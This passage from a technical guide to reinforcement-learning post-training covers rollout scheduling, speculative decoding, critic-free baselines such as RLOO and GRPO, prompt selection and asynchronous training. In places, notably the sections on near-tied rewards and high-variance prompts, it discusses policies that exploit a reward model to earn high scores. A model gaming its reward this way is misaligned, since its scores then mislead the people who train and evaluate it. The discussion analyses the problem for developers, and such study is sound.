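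Before these changes, with a 14-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge, judging took 7% of the step's time and rollout took 71%. Shorter rollouts make scoring a larger share of the step, so RollPacker scores each response as soon as it's finished, while the policy is still generating others. It runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy, because a GPU reserved for the judge was only about 23% busy. For code, it stops a test that runs 1.5 times as long as the slowest correct solution so far, keeping this time limit between 2 and 30 seconds. This changes some rewards, because a correct but slow program can score zero. In long rounds, RollPacker also starts computing gradients before all the responses are finished, but it updates the weights only after they are.

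The table shows the speed-up over veRL, the open-source version of HybridFlow, as the team added these parts one after another. The policies were Qwen2.5 models on H800 GPUs, and the rewards were an even mix of mathematics checks, code tests and an LLM judge.

| | 7B, 16 GPUs | 14B, 32 GPUs | 32B, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long rounds | 1.30× | 1.48× | 2.21× |
| Plus faster, overlapped scoring | 2.01× | 1.99× | 2.48× |
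| Plus the remaining parts | 2.03× | 2.22× | 2.56× |

The maximum response length rose with model size, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the growing benefit of short rounds probably comes more from longer responses than from larger models. For the smallest model, most of the gain comes from scoring. Compared with a rival system to which Gao, Zhao and colleagues had added overlapped scoring, the speed-up was only 1.14× for the 7B model but 2.24× for the 32B model. Validation scores stayed close to the baseline's over about 80 steps.

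### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* generates several tokens of a response each time the policy's weights are read. A *draft* that takes little compute, such as a much smaller model, proposes the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass.

If the draft gave a proposed token probability q and the policy gives it probability p, the engine keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it drops the remaining proposals and samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it keeps every proposal, the same pass yields one extra token.

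This procedure reproduces the policy's distribution exactly, even with a bad draft, though a bad draft slows generation. Suppose the policy would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft proposes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The engine keeps three quarters of the "yes" proposals, so it outputs "yes" 60% of the time. It keeps every "no" proposal and replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", so it outputs "no" the other 40% of the time.

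If the engine accepts each token with probability α and the draft proposes γ tokens, one pass yields on average

τ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.57 and γ = 3, each pass of the large model yields 2.1 tokens on average. Whether this saves time depends on the batch size. When the example chip has 8 responses left, checking four tokens for each takes 1.3 milliseconds of arithmetic, which fits within the 5 milliseconds spent reading the weights. Generation then runs about twice as fast, before counting the time spent drafting. With 64 responses, the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds, which cancels the gain, and with 128, speculation halves the speed. Speculation therefore works best on the last few long responses, when most of the batch's slots are empty.

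The policy also changes at every update, so a fixed draft model matches it less closely as training goes on, and the engine rejects more of the draft's proposals. *NgramRL* (2026) adds that a separate draft model needs memory that the policy, its optimiser and the cache have already filled. The engine can instead copy draft tokens from earlier responses to the same prompts. *Beat the long tail* (2025) reports that a method of this kind, which needs no draft training, cuts rollout time by up to 50%.

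NVIDIA built speculative decoding into its training framework, NeMo RL. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a checker, using 32 GB200 GPUs. Rollouts were 1.5 times faster than ordinary generation in the same framework for the version that could already reason, and 1.8 times faster for the base model. Whole training steps were 1.35 and 1.41 times faster, respectively. The accuracy curves overlapped, as expected. The paper's headline figure of 2.5× for a 235-billion-parameter model comes from a simulation.

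Their other settings were less successful. For the reasoning model, proposing 3 tokens at a time gave the 1.5× speed-up, but proposing 5 or 7 made generation slower than using no draft. Drafting from repeated word sequences yielded 2.05 tokens per pass but still doubled the rollout time. A draft model trained on general chat gave a speed-up of only 1.19×, or 1.26× when they kept updating it during training. Updating made no difference for the draft model trained on the policy's own mathematics responses, so keeping a draft model up to date may matter less than starting with one that matches the policy well.

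*EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the draft model from going out of date by making a new one at every step, a copy of the current policy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding takes 1.3–2.6 seconds per step. The full-precision policy checks every token, so the rounding doesn't affect the responses, whereas it would if the rounded copy generated them alone. The engine accepted 95–98% of the proposed tokens. The system uses a simple model of the hardware to keep speculation off until enough responses have finished for speculation to speed up generation.

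On 8 A100 GPUs, again training on math problems with checked answers, this method cut rollout time for Qwen2.5-7B by 24.2% and step time by 15.6%, compared with veRL using vLLM. Step time fell by 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and 7.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Speculation is normally off for only the first 6–11% of decoding steps, but leaving it on from the start made the 14B model's rollouts 3.8% slower than ordinary generation. The step-time saving reached 34% when responses could run to 16,000 tokens and sampling was less random.

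Kim and colleagues also tested competing drafts. One that reused earlier responses slowed rollouts on all three models, and a trained draft slowed Llama's rollouts by 37%. These results suggest that speculative decoding is worth testing on one's own workload before relying on it. They don't refute the results of *Beat the long tail* or of Iso and colleagues, which came from different drafts.

### What happens to the long responses

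These methods differ in what they do to the training data.

| Effect on the data | Methods |
|---|---|
| None | Continuous batching, shared prompts, overlapped scoring, exact speculative decoding |
| Same responses in a different order | Grouping by length |
| Long responses arrive late, partly written by older policies | APRIL, OPPO |
| Some long responses dropped or cut off | RollPacker's short rounds, TAILROLL's early stops, length limits |

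Even changing the order of responses can affect training. Long responses often belong to hard prompts, so grouping responses by length fills some updates almost entirely with hard prompts and others with easy ones. SortedRL, one of the surveyed systems, deliberately uses this grouping as a curriculum, and its paper attributes part of the gain in quality to it.

Dropping responses has a stronger effect. For example, a policy might answer a prompt briefly half of the time, with 20% success, and at length the other half, with 60% success. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

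| Treatment of long responses | Average advantage, long | Average advantage, brief |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Cut them off and score them 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Drop them | – | 0 |

Letting the long responses finish trains the policy to reason at length, which is right for this prompt. Cutting them off trains it to be brief. Dropping them gives no training signal about length, and the policy is never rewarded for its best answers.

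RollPacker gives every prompt its turn but discards some responses, so it does more than reorder the data, contrary to what Gao, Zhao and colleagues argue. If a fifth of the responses to a prompt are long, the first 8 of 10 to finish contain only about 6% long ones on average. The true bias against long responses is smaller, because some of these prompts will move to a long round, where no responses are discarded. The validation scores show no harm from this bias.

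*T1* (2026), on training an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, reports that with oversampling, the scheduler cancelled 48 of 561 attempts in one step. The batch was still full, so a counter of completed batches hid the loss. Shuffling the prompts doesn't help, because slow tasks still finish last. The developers kept using oversampling because it saves time, but they regard its effect on long tasks as an open question. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a related problem in continuous generation, where short responses finish first and dominate the early batches. DeepSeek's system can discard some of these short responses and limit how many responses from each dataset run at once.

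A bias towards easy prompts can also make training look better than it is. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a system that was more likely to reject responses from much older policies earned a higher training reward late in a mathematics run than a synchronous system did. In a separate test with a fixed policy, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have older responses, so part of the higher reward may come from removing hard problems.

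Length limits have the best-documented effects. *DLER* (2025) found that, early in training with a length penalty, about half of the prompts earned zero reward on all 16 responses, mostly because every response was too long, so the policy learned only from the easier prompts. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) left over-long responses out of the update instead of penalising them, and Qwen3-8B-Base still learned to write shorter responses under an 8,000-token limit. Leaving them out could also improve accuracy on short and medium tasks. In instruction-tuned models, a growing share of the over-long responses were endless repetitive loops, so excluding those lost nothing useful.

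To encourage brevity, *DARTS* (2026) generates more responses than it needs and keeps mostly the shortest, plus a few of the longest complete ones to preserve deeper reasoning. Other developers raise the limit on response length during training. According to the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, DeepScaleR raised its limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens, and used 3,800 A100-hours, compared with the 70,000 its developers estimated for training at full length throughout.

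A system can also choose which responses to stop. ESPO, another method in the survey, uses the policy's own token probabilities to identify and stop responses that appear to be failing. It saved over 20% of tokens and reached 46.3% on AIME 2024, against 42.4% when the researchers stopped responses at random at the same rate. It stopped responses that would have succeeded at a rate of 2.7%. That rate is acceptable in mathematics, where an early mistake often ruins the rest of a response, but the approach is riskier when the reward depends on how a response ends.

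These measurements come from tasks with automatic checks. In preference training, the bias could help at first by offsetting the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher, or it could remove careful answers to difficult questions. A developer can find out without much extra compute by recording the length and prompt type of every dropped response, and by comparing raw and length-controlled win rates with those of a short run that waits for every response.

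## Replacing the critic and choosing what to sample

Besides speeding up generation, a developer can save compute by dropping the critic, one of the two models PPO trains, and by generating fewer responses that the policy can't learn from. Both savings depend on comparing several responses to the same prompt.

### The critic and its cost

The critic predicts the reward at each token, so PPO can evaluate parts of a response separately. If the predicted reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over one sentence of a proof, that sentence probably contains a mistake. PPO can then make that sentence less likely, even if the rest of the proof is good.

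A setting called λ controls how heavily PPO relies on the critic's predictions. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the reward the response earned minus the critic's prediction at that point, so a bad prediction adds noise but doesn't bias the policy's updates on average. At lower values, the critic's later predictions partly replace the real reward, which is called *bootstrapping*. This makes the advantages less noisy, but the critic's errors bias them.

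The critic trains alongside the policy, learning to predict the rewards that follow. Lambert writes that it usually starts as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT, and that researchers have not yet established best practices for training a critic from a language model.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each weight. With four models of 7 billion parameters, that gives:

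| Model | Memory |
|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 112 GB |
| Reference (frozen) | 14 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB |
| Total with critic | 252 GB |
| Total without critic | 140 GB |

Activations and caches come on top. Even so, 252 GB needs at least four 80 GB chips, while 140 GB just fits on two.

Dropping the critic also removes 8N of the 20N operations per token counted earlier. On the example chip, this cuts the step time by 24%, from 21.5 to 16.4 seconds. The time falls by a smaller share than the operation count because the rollout takes as long as before.

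### Other responses as the baseline

Without a critic, PPO's successors need another baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1).

If four responses score 5, 3, 2 and 2, the first has a baseline of 2.33 and an advantage of 2.67. The second has an advantage of 0, and the last two have −1.33 each.

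Subtracting this baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline b_i contributes −b_i ∇log π(y_i) to the gradient, where π(y_i) is the probability of response i. The policy samples the responses independently, so b_i doesn't depend on y_i, and one can average over y_i with b_i held fixed. That average is zero, because

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

with the sums running over all possible responses. The baseline does reduce the noise. If all four scores were about 10 points higher, training without a baseline would push every response up hard, and only the small differences between the pushes would carry information.

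Subtracting the average score of all k responses, including the response itself, gives the same advantages multiplied by (k − 1)/k, which is equivalent to using a slightly smaller learning rate. In the example, the first response's advantage would be 2 instead of 2.67. In ReMax, a 2023 method, the policy generates one extra response by always choosing the most likely token, and that response's score is the baseline. This baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response either, so the same proof applies.

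Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its R1 models, adds a division:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. It keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than subtracting it from the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. With pass-or-fail rewards, let p be the share of the group's responses that pass. Without the division, the group's update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradients of its passing and failing responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that p(1 − p) is the square of the standard deviation, so dividing makes the multiplier the standard deviation instead.

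| Right answers out of 8 | Weight without division | Weight with division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the weight of a prompt with one right answer from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split one. Dr. GRPO removes this division because it favours very easy and very hard prompts. Lambert notes that removing it has a drawback, since a hard prompt with a single right answer may be the very one worth learning from. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's and not dividing at all, and found that all three performed about equally well. They used an automatic checker for mathematics, and the choice matters more with a reward model.

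### Early evidence from preference training

In 2024, most developers still considered PPO the standard method for RLHF. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO guards against destructively noisy updates, which are rarely a problem in preference training. Such updates can ruin the random policy that reinforcement learning often starts from, but a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, PPO earned more reward the closer λ was to 1, and its clipping took effect less than 5% of the time.

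They trained on summaries and dialogue with learned reward models. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference summaries, or with the dialogue responses annotators had preferred.

| Win rate | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Critic as baseline only, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| No critic, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
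| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The two middle rows are the most informative. A full-sized critic did no better as a baseline than a running average of past rewards, which takes almost no compute. RLOO did better than both, but sampling four responses requires more generation.

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO in the last column is harder to trust. PPO's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so that PPO run probably went wrong in a way that better tuning might have fixed. The win rates are also not corrected for length. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study overoptimisation, so their results don't show whether reward gained without a critic is more or less likely to come from exploiting the reward model.

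### When a critic still pays

After DeepSeek-R1, open-source developers largely abandoned critics. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested that decision in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same objective, so the two differed only in how they compute advantages.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the update. Let c be the cosine between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that c = 1 means perfect alignment. Let ν measure how noisy the gradient from a single response is. With B responses per update, the expected cosine is roughly

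c / √(1 + ν/B).

A larger batch reduces noise but can't raise the cosine above c. Bootstrapping from a critic lowers ν, which helps small batches, but it also lowers c, which hurts large ones. For example, suppose PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000 (these values are invented). With 128 responses, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.23 for GRPO. With 8,192, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 3,200 responses.

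The language model runs followed this pattern. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9–2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks in a computer terminal with Qwen3.5-4B, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The critic saved compute when it replaced extra responses. PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, the batch was large enough without a critic, and GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute.

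It is uncertain how much of this carries over to preference training. All the rewards came from automatic checks, and the critics received information hidden from the policy: a reference answer and solution in mathematics, and the grading tests in the terminal tasks. A question such as "How should I apologise to my sister?" has no answer key. In Wei and colleagues' control experiments, noise grew with task length, which suggests that short chat responses need a critic less than long tasks do. The terminal comparison used one training run per setting.

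The critic can also be smaller than the policy. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, a critic with 1 billion parameters needs only 16 GB. Wei and colleagues also mention SAPO, a method in which the critic shares most of its network with the policy. For ordinary preference training, RLOO or GRPO still seems the sensible first choice, but a small critic is worth trying if responses are long or the batch has to be small.

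### Groups with identical rewards

Comparing responses within a group fails when they all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the compute used to generate the group is wasted. With a pass rate of p, eight independent responses all earn the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Identical rewards, 8 responses | Identical rewards, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
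| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 72% |

The figures for a pass rate of 0.1 are the same as for 0.9, and those for 0.02 are the same as for 0.98. As the policy improves, prompts move to the higher pass rates further down the table, and the waste grows. Larger groups tie less often, but each requires generating more responses and waiting for the slowest of them. When Khatri and colleagues held the total batch fixed and varied the responses per prompt from 8 to 32, the fitted curves hardly changed.

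*Zero-variance filtering* is the simplest remedy. The trainer leaves groups with identical rewards out of the update and averages over the rest. This saves the training operations for those groups but none of the generation. It also keeps tied groups from shrinking the update. Without it, they add nothing to the gradient but still count in the average, so a batch in which half the groups tie produces an update half as large. Khatri and colleagues found that filtering raised the ceiling of their mathematics runs.

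They also tried permanently removing any prompt that the policy had answered correctly at least 90% of the time, and the ceiling rose again. Removing a prompt also saves the compute of generating responses to it. The method assumes that a prompt that has become easy stays easy. That seems safe enough for arithmetic, but a policy may handle a delicate request well early in training and badly later, when it has learned to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

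*Dynamic sampling*, part of the GRPO variant DAPO, replaces the discarded groups by drawing more prompts until the batch is full of groups with differing rewards. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.9, the system would have to generate responses for 1.76 times as many prompts as the batch holds. This extra generation increases as the policy improves.

GRESO tries to avoid that overhead by using each prompt's earlier rewards to predict which prompts are worth sampling. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) compared it with plain GRPO on four models. GRESO scored 0.2–1.2 points higher when allowed about twice as many rollouts. With equal numbers of rollouts, it scored about a point lower on three models and the same on the fourth. Because GRESO needs earlier rewards, it can't start filtering until the second pass through the data. In the same study, the two smallest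 models made about 80% of their total gain during the first pass, so the filtering misses most of their learning.

*Down-sampling* generates a large group of responses and trains on only some of them. PODS, for example, keeps the responses with the most diverse rewards. This is worthwhile if training on a response takes more compute than generating it, as it can when responses are short. For long reasoning, generating responses takes more compute than training on them, so discarding them is wasteful.

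### Progressive allocation

Jiang and colleagues instead decide where to spend responses while generating them. Their method, VIGOR, works like this for a batch of 64 prompts:

1. Generate 2 responses to each prompt, and keep the 32 prompts whose rewards vary most.
2. Generate 4 more for each of those, and keep the best 16 by the same measure.
3. Generate 8 more for each of those, and keep 8.
4. Generate 16 more for each of the last 8.

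Each round takes 128 responses, for a total of 512, the same as giving every prompt 8. But 32 prompts end up with 2 responses, 16 with 6, 8 with 14 and 8 with 30. The trainer then uses all 512 responses.

On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, VIGOR reached the target accuracy with 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Across the four models, its best average score was 0.5–1.3 points higher than GRPO's. On programming problems with Qwen3-8B, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer rollouts and raised the share of fully solved problems from 44.0% to 45.7%. The extra rounds added almost no time per step. In a separate test with groups of 32, PODS needed 5.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR and took four times as long, though this comparison comes from VIGOR's developers. The rewards in all these tests came from automatic checks.

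Two responses are a crude test of whether a prompt is informative, because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, the most informative kind, still gives identical rewards half the time and may then get no more responses. Even so, starting with four responses and using fewer rounds worked less well. The number of responses now depends on the rewards, so the earlier proof, which relied on a fixed group size, no longer guarantees an unbiased gradient. The mathematics scores are also slightly inflated for every method, because the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks.

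### Near-ties from a reward model

A reward model gives scores such as 2.01 and 1.99, so exact ties are rare and zero-variance filtering removes almost nothing. GRPO then treats these two groups identically:

| Scores | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01, 2.00, 2.00, 1.99 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 4, 2, 2, 0 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best response would beat the worst 98% of the time in the second group, but only 50.5% of the time in the first. Dividing by the standard deviation produces a strong training signal even from the first group's tiny difference in quality.

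*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by treating each score as true quality plus noise, so the variance within a group is the sum of the two variances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it makes up 8% of the variance when true quality has a standard deviation of 1.0, and 90% when that falls to 0.1. After the division, both groups have the same total influence on the policy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the gradient, which is inversely proportional to the reward variance. With the noise held constant, reducing the standard deviation of the rewards tenfold raises the bound a hundredfold.

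Li and colleagues tested the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 chat prompts, 8 responses per prompt and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%, with GPT-4o as judge. The raw win rate rose by about the same amount, so longer answers don't explain the gain. In two variants that also rewarded diversity, removing the division raised the length-controlled rate by 3.5 and 5.3 points. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems scored by a checker, in line with what Khatri and colleagues found.

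There are arguments for keeping the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits it with reducing gradient variance and stabilizing training. In *GDPO* (2026), small Qwen models learned to call software tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and a correct format. Models trained with GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, but those trained without the division never did, and their average accuracy was a point lower. When rewards have different scales, removing the division can let one outweigh another.

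The division also limits the effect of one extremely high score. In a group of eight, no response can have an advantage above √7, or 2.65. If seven responses score 1 and the eighth scores 9 by exploiting the reward model, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 7 without. The limited advantage still does harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which one unreliable score pulls up the group mean, so the response with that score gets an advantage of +1.66 and a good response gets −0.15.

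Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch looks like a reasonable compromise for learned rewards. It keeps the overall scale steady without enlarging the differences within a near-tied group, and a developer can cap extreme scores separately. Near-tied groups then have little influence, as they should, but generating them still takes compute.

### High variance and unreliable rewards

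It is tempting to use VIGOR with a reward model and give more responses to prompts with widely spread scores. With a checker, a wide spread means that the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With a reward model, it can also mean that the reward model is confused. In this invented example, the second prompt looks more promising than the first:

| | Spread in true quality | Noise | Spread in scores | Share of variance from noise |
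|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 92% |

A system that selects prompts by variance would choose prompt B and use its extra responses to learn the reward model's mistakes. How often this happens depends on how much the noise differs between prompts, which none of the studies above measures.

The closest evidence is about high scores rather than spread. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) investigated why adding new prompts had failed to improve a policy trained with a learned reward. Many of the highest-scoring responses to those prompts were reward hacking, and were worse than the best responses the team had selected earlier. The team therefore trained first on prompts with low scores. Choosing prompts by a reward model's output can favor prompts where the model is wrong,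 at least when the criterion is a high score.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compared two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On responses from the starting policy, their disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On responses from a model trained to find weaknesses in the reward model, the correlation was −0.70, so the responses the two reward models disagreed about most tended to be bad. If ordinary training has a similar effect, selecting for variance would be fairly harmless at first and become riskier as the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

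*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that the gradient of the expected reward vanishes when reward variance is low, so a policy trained without any high-variance prompts would barely learn.

A second reward model could help separate differences in true quality from noise. If both models' scores equal true quality plus independent noise, the covariance between their scores within a group equals the variance in true quality. Using this covariance instead of the variance of one model's scores would lower the figure for prompt A from 0.73 to 0.64 and for prompt B from 1.09 to 0.09, so the system would correctly prefer A. On the example chip, the second model would make a step without a critic about 8% longer. The estimate would be very noisy with only two responses per prompt, so the first selection should wait until there are at least four. Like any ensemble, the two models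 would miss mistakes they share, and a developer would need gold scores on a sample of the selected prompts to find them.

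## Training while responses are still being generated

An *asynchronous* system generates responses and updates the policy at the same time, usually on separate chips, instead of alternating between the two. This removes much of the waiting for long responses, but it trains the policy on responses from earlier versions of itself.

Nearly all the evidence on asynchronous training comes from mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. None of the studies described here reports a comparison scored by a learned reward model. (An earlier study of asynchronous RLHF, by Noukhovitch and colleagues, did use learned rewards.)

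### Staleness

*Staleness* is the number of updates between the policy that generated a response and the policy being trained on it. If version 12 of the policy generated a response and the trainer uses it to turn version 15 into version 16, the staleness is 3.

Staleness is different from repeated use, in which the trainer makes several updates on the same responses. Repeated use also makes the data off-policy, since the policy has changed by the second pass, and it adds the risk of overfitting to those responses. A system can train on stale responses while using each one only once. For example, it can generate one large batch, split it into k smaller ones and make one update on each, so that the last small batch has a staleness of k − 1. Khatri and colleagues call this method *PPO-off-policy-k* and describe it as the default for asynchronous training.

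Staleness is the number of updates, which doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Ten updates at a tiny learning rate can change the policy less than one large update.

### Three timelines

Suppose one group of chips generates responses and another trains the model. The longest response in a batch takes 10 seconds, and an update takes 5. If the generating chips always have new prompts, they finish a batch's worth of responses every 5 seconds. The numbers in the table are batches.

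| Seconds | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation: generating | 1 | 1 | idle | 2 | 2 | idle |
| Strict alternation: training | idle | idle | 1 | idle | idle | 2 |
| One step behind: generating | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One step behind: training | idle | idle | 1 | idle | 2 | idle |
| Streaming: generating | busy | busy | busy | busy | busy | busy |
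| Streaming: training | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Strict alternation makes an update every 15 seconds, always on fresh data. A system that runs one step behind generates the next batch while it trains on the last one, so it makes an update every 10 seconds, but every response from the second batch on has a staleness of 1. The generating chips still wait for the longest response in each batch.

In continuous streaming, the design of a system called PipelineRL, generation never stops. After each update, the generating chips load the new weights and use them to continue their unfinished responses. The trainer takes responses as soon as enough are finished, so it makes an update every 5 seconds. A response that takes 10 seconds to generate spans two updates, so when it is finished, its first tokens are about two updates old and its last tokens are nearly current.

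PipelineRL also keeps the KV cache from the old weights, so the new policy continues from intermediate results that it would have computed slightly differently. Recomputing them would remove this error but would take time after every update, especially for long responses.

The timeline makes strict alternation look worse than it usually is, because many synchronous systems use the same chips for both phases. Suppose 8 chips generate 30 responses each in 10 seconds and then spend 10 seconds on the update, for a 20-second step. Running both phases at the same time with 4 chips each saves nothing, because the update alone then takes 20 seconds. But the example chip can generate about 125 responses in nearly the same time as 30, so 2 chips can generate all 240. The other 6 finish the update in 13.3 seconds, so using fewer chips for generation makes the step 1.5 times faster.

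### Limits on staleness

If nothing limits staleness, the generating chips could build up a queue of responses that are dozens of updates old by the time the trainer reaches them. AReaL, an asynchronous training system, therefore lets users set a maximum staleness. It also changes PPO's objective to use two ratios. One corrects for the response having come from an older policy, and the other limits how far an update can move the policy from a more recent version. A limit measured from a very old policy could block small, harmless updates.

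DORA, which Hu and colleagues built, never changes the weights in the middle of a response. When a new version of the policy is ready, some of the chips that generate responses load it and start new ones, while others keep the old weights and finish theirs. At most K versions run at once, which limits staleness. The system drops the oldest version only after the trainer has received all of its responses, so it doesn't discard slow ones.

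As an old version of the model finishes its responses, DORA moves the remaining ones onto fewer chips and gives the freed chips to newer versions. A response's KV cache can move with it, because the weights that produced the cache haven't changed. Without this reshuffling, a few old responses tied up too many chips, and rollouts of a 560-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as in a synchronous system.

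With Qwen2.5-32B on 128 H800 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training in the same framework, and 1.11 times as many as training with partial rollouts. In a 100-step test with K = 3, its training reward stayed close to that of the synchronous run, while partial rollouts and the one-step-behind design ended lower, though 100 steps is a short test of quality. These are long reasoning workloads, where a checker usually provides the reward.

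### Overlap without staleness

Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, overlap the two phases without using any stale responses. Each iteration works like this:

1. The generating chips load the current weights and start a batch of prompts.
2. As soon as all the responses to a prompt are finished, the trainer computes their gradient and adds it to a running total. It doesn't change the weights yet.
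3. After the last prompt, the trainer applies the total as a single update and sends out the new weights.

The same policy writes every response, and it is still the current policy when the trainer computes the gradients. The order in which the trainer adds them up doesn't matter, so the result is the same update that a synchronous system would make, apart from rounding. (RollPacker's long rounds use the same idea.)

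An iteration now takes about as long as the slower phase, instead of the sum of both:

speed-up ≈ (T_roll + T_train) / max(T_roll, T_train) ≤ 2.

The speed-up reaches 2x only if generation and training take equally long and overlap perfectly. The trainer still has to wait for the slowest prompt, so this design helps less when a few responses are much longer than the rest.

Lu and Luo trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with checked answers, using 16 Ascend processors. Training while responses were still being generated gave 1.92 times the throughput of their synchronous version, which uses separate chips for generation and training and leaves each group idle while the other works. The throughput was only 1.24 times that of veRL, which uses the same chips for both phases. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 1.61 times that of veRL. Accuracy was about the same in each case.

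They also compared their system with AReaL on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. AReaL reached 68.1% accuracy with a maximum staleness of 1, compared with 77.6% for periodic asynchrony and 78.2% for veRL. They suggest that stale data may explain the gap. This result is weak evidence against AReaL because it comes from one small test by developers of a competing system. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found AReaL the best of the existing asynchronous methods they tried.

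### The importance ratio

A response from an old policy μ isn't a fair sample of what the current policy π would write. The trainer can correct for this by giving each response a weight. For any quantity f(y) that depends on the response y,

E over π [f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × f(y) = E over μ [ρ(y) f(y)],

where ρ(y) = π(y)/μ(y) is the importance ratio. The correction is exact on average, as long as the old policy could have written everything that the current one might.

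Suppose the old policy answered complaints with an apology 50% of the time, and the current one does so 80% of the time. Each apology gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and any other answer gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Out of 100 old responses, the 50 apologies now count as 80 and the other 50 as 20, the same split the current policy would produce.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the response's ratio is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. With token ratios of 0.98, it is about 0.00004. A single response can therefore outweigh the rest of the batch.

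Token ratios usually vary in both directions, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the average ratio is 1. For T tokens, the ratio of the whole response then has a variance of

e^(Ts²) − 1.

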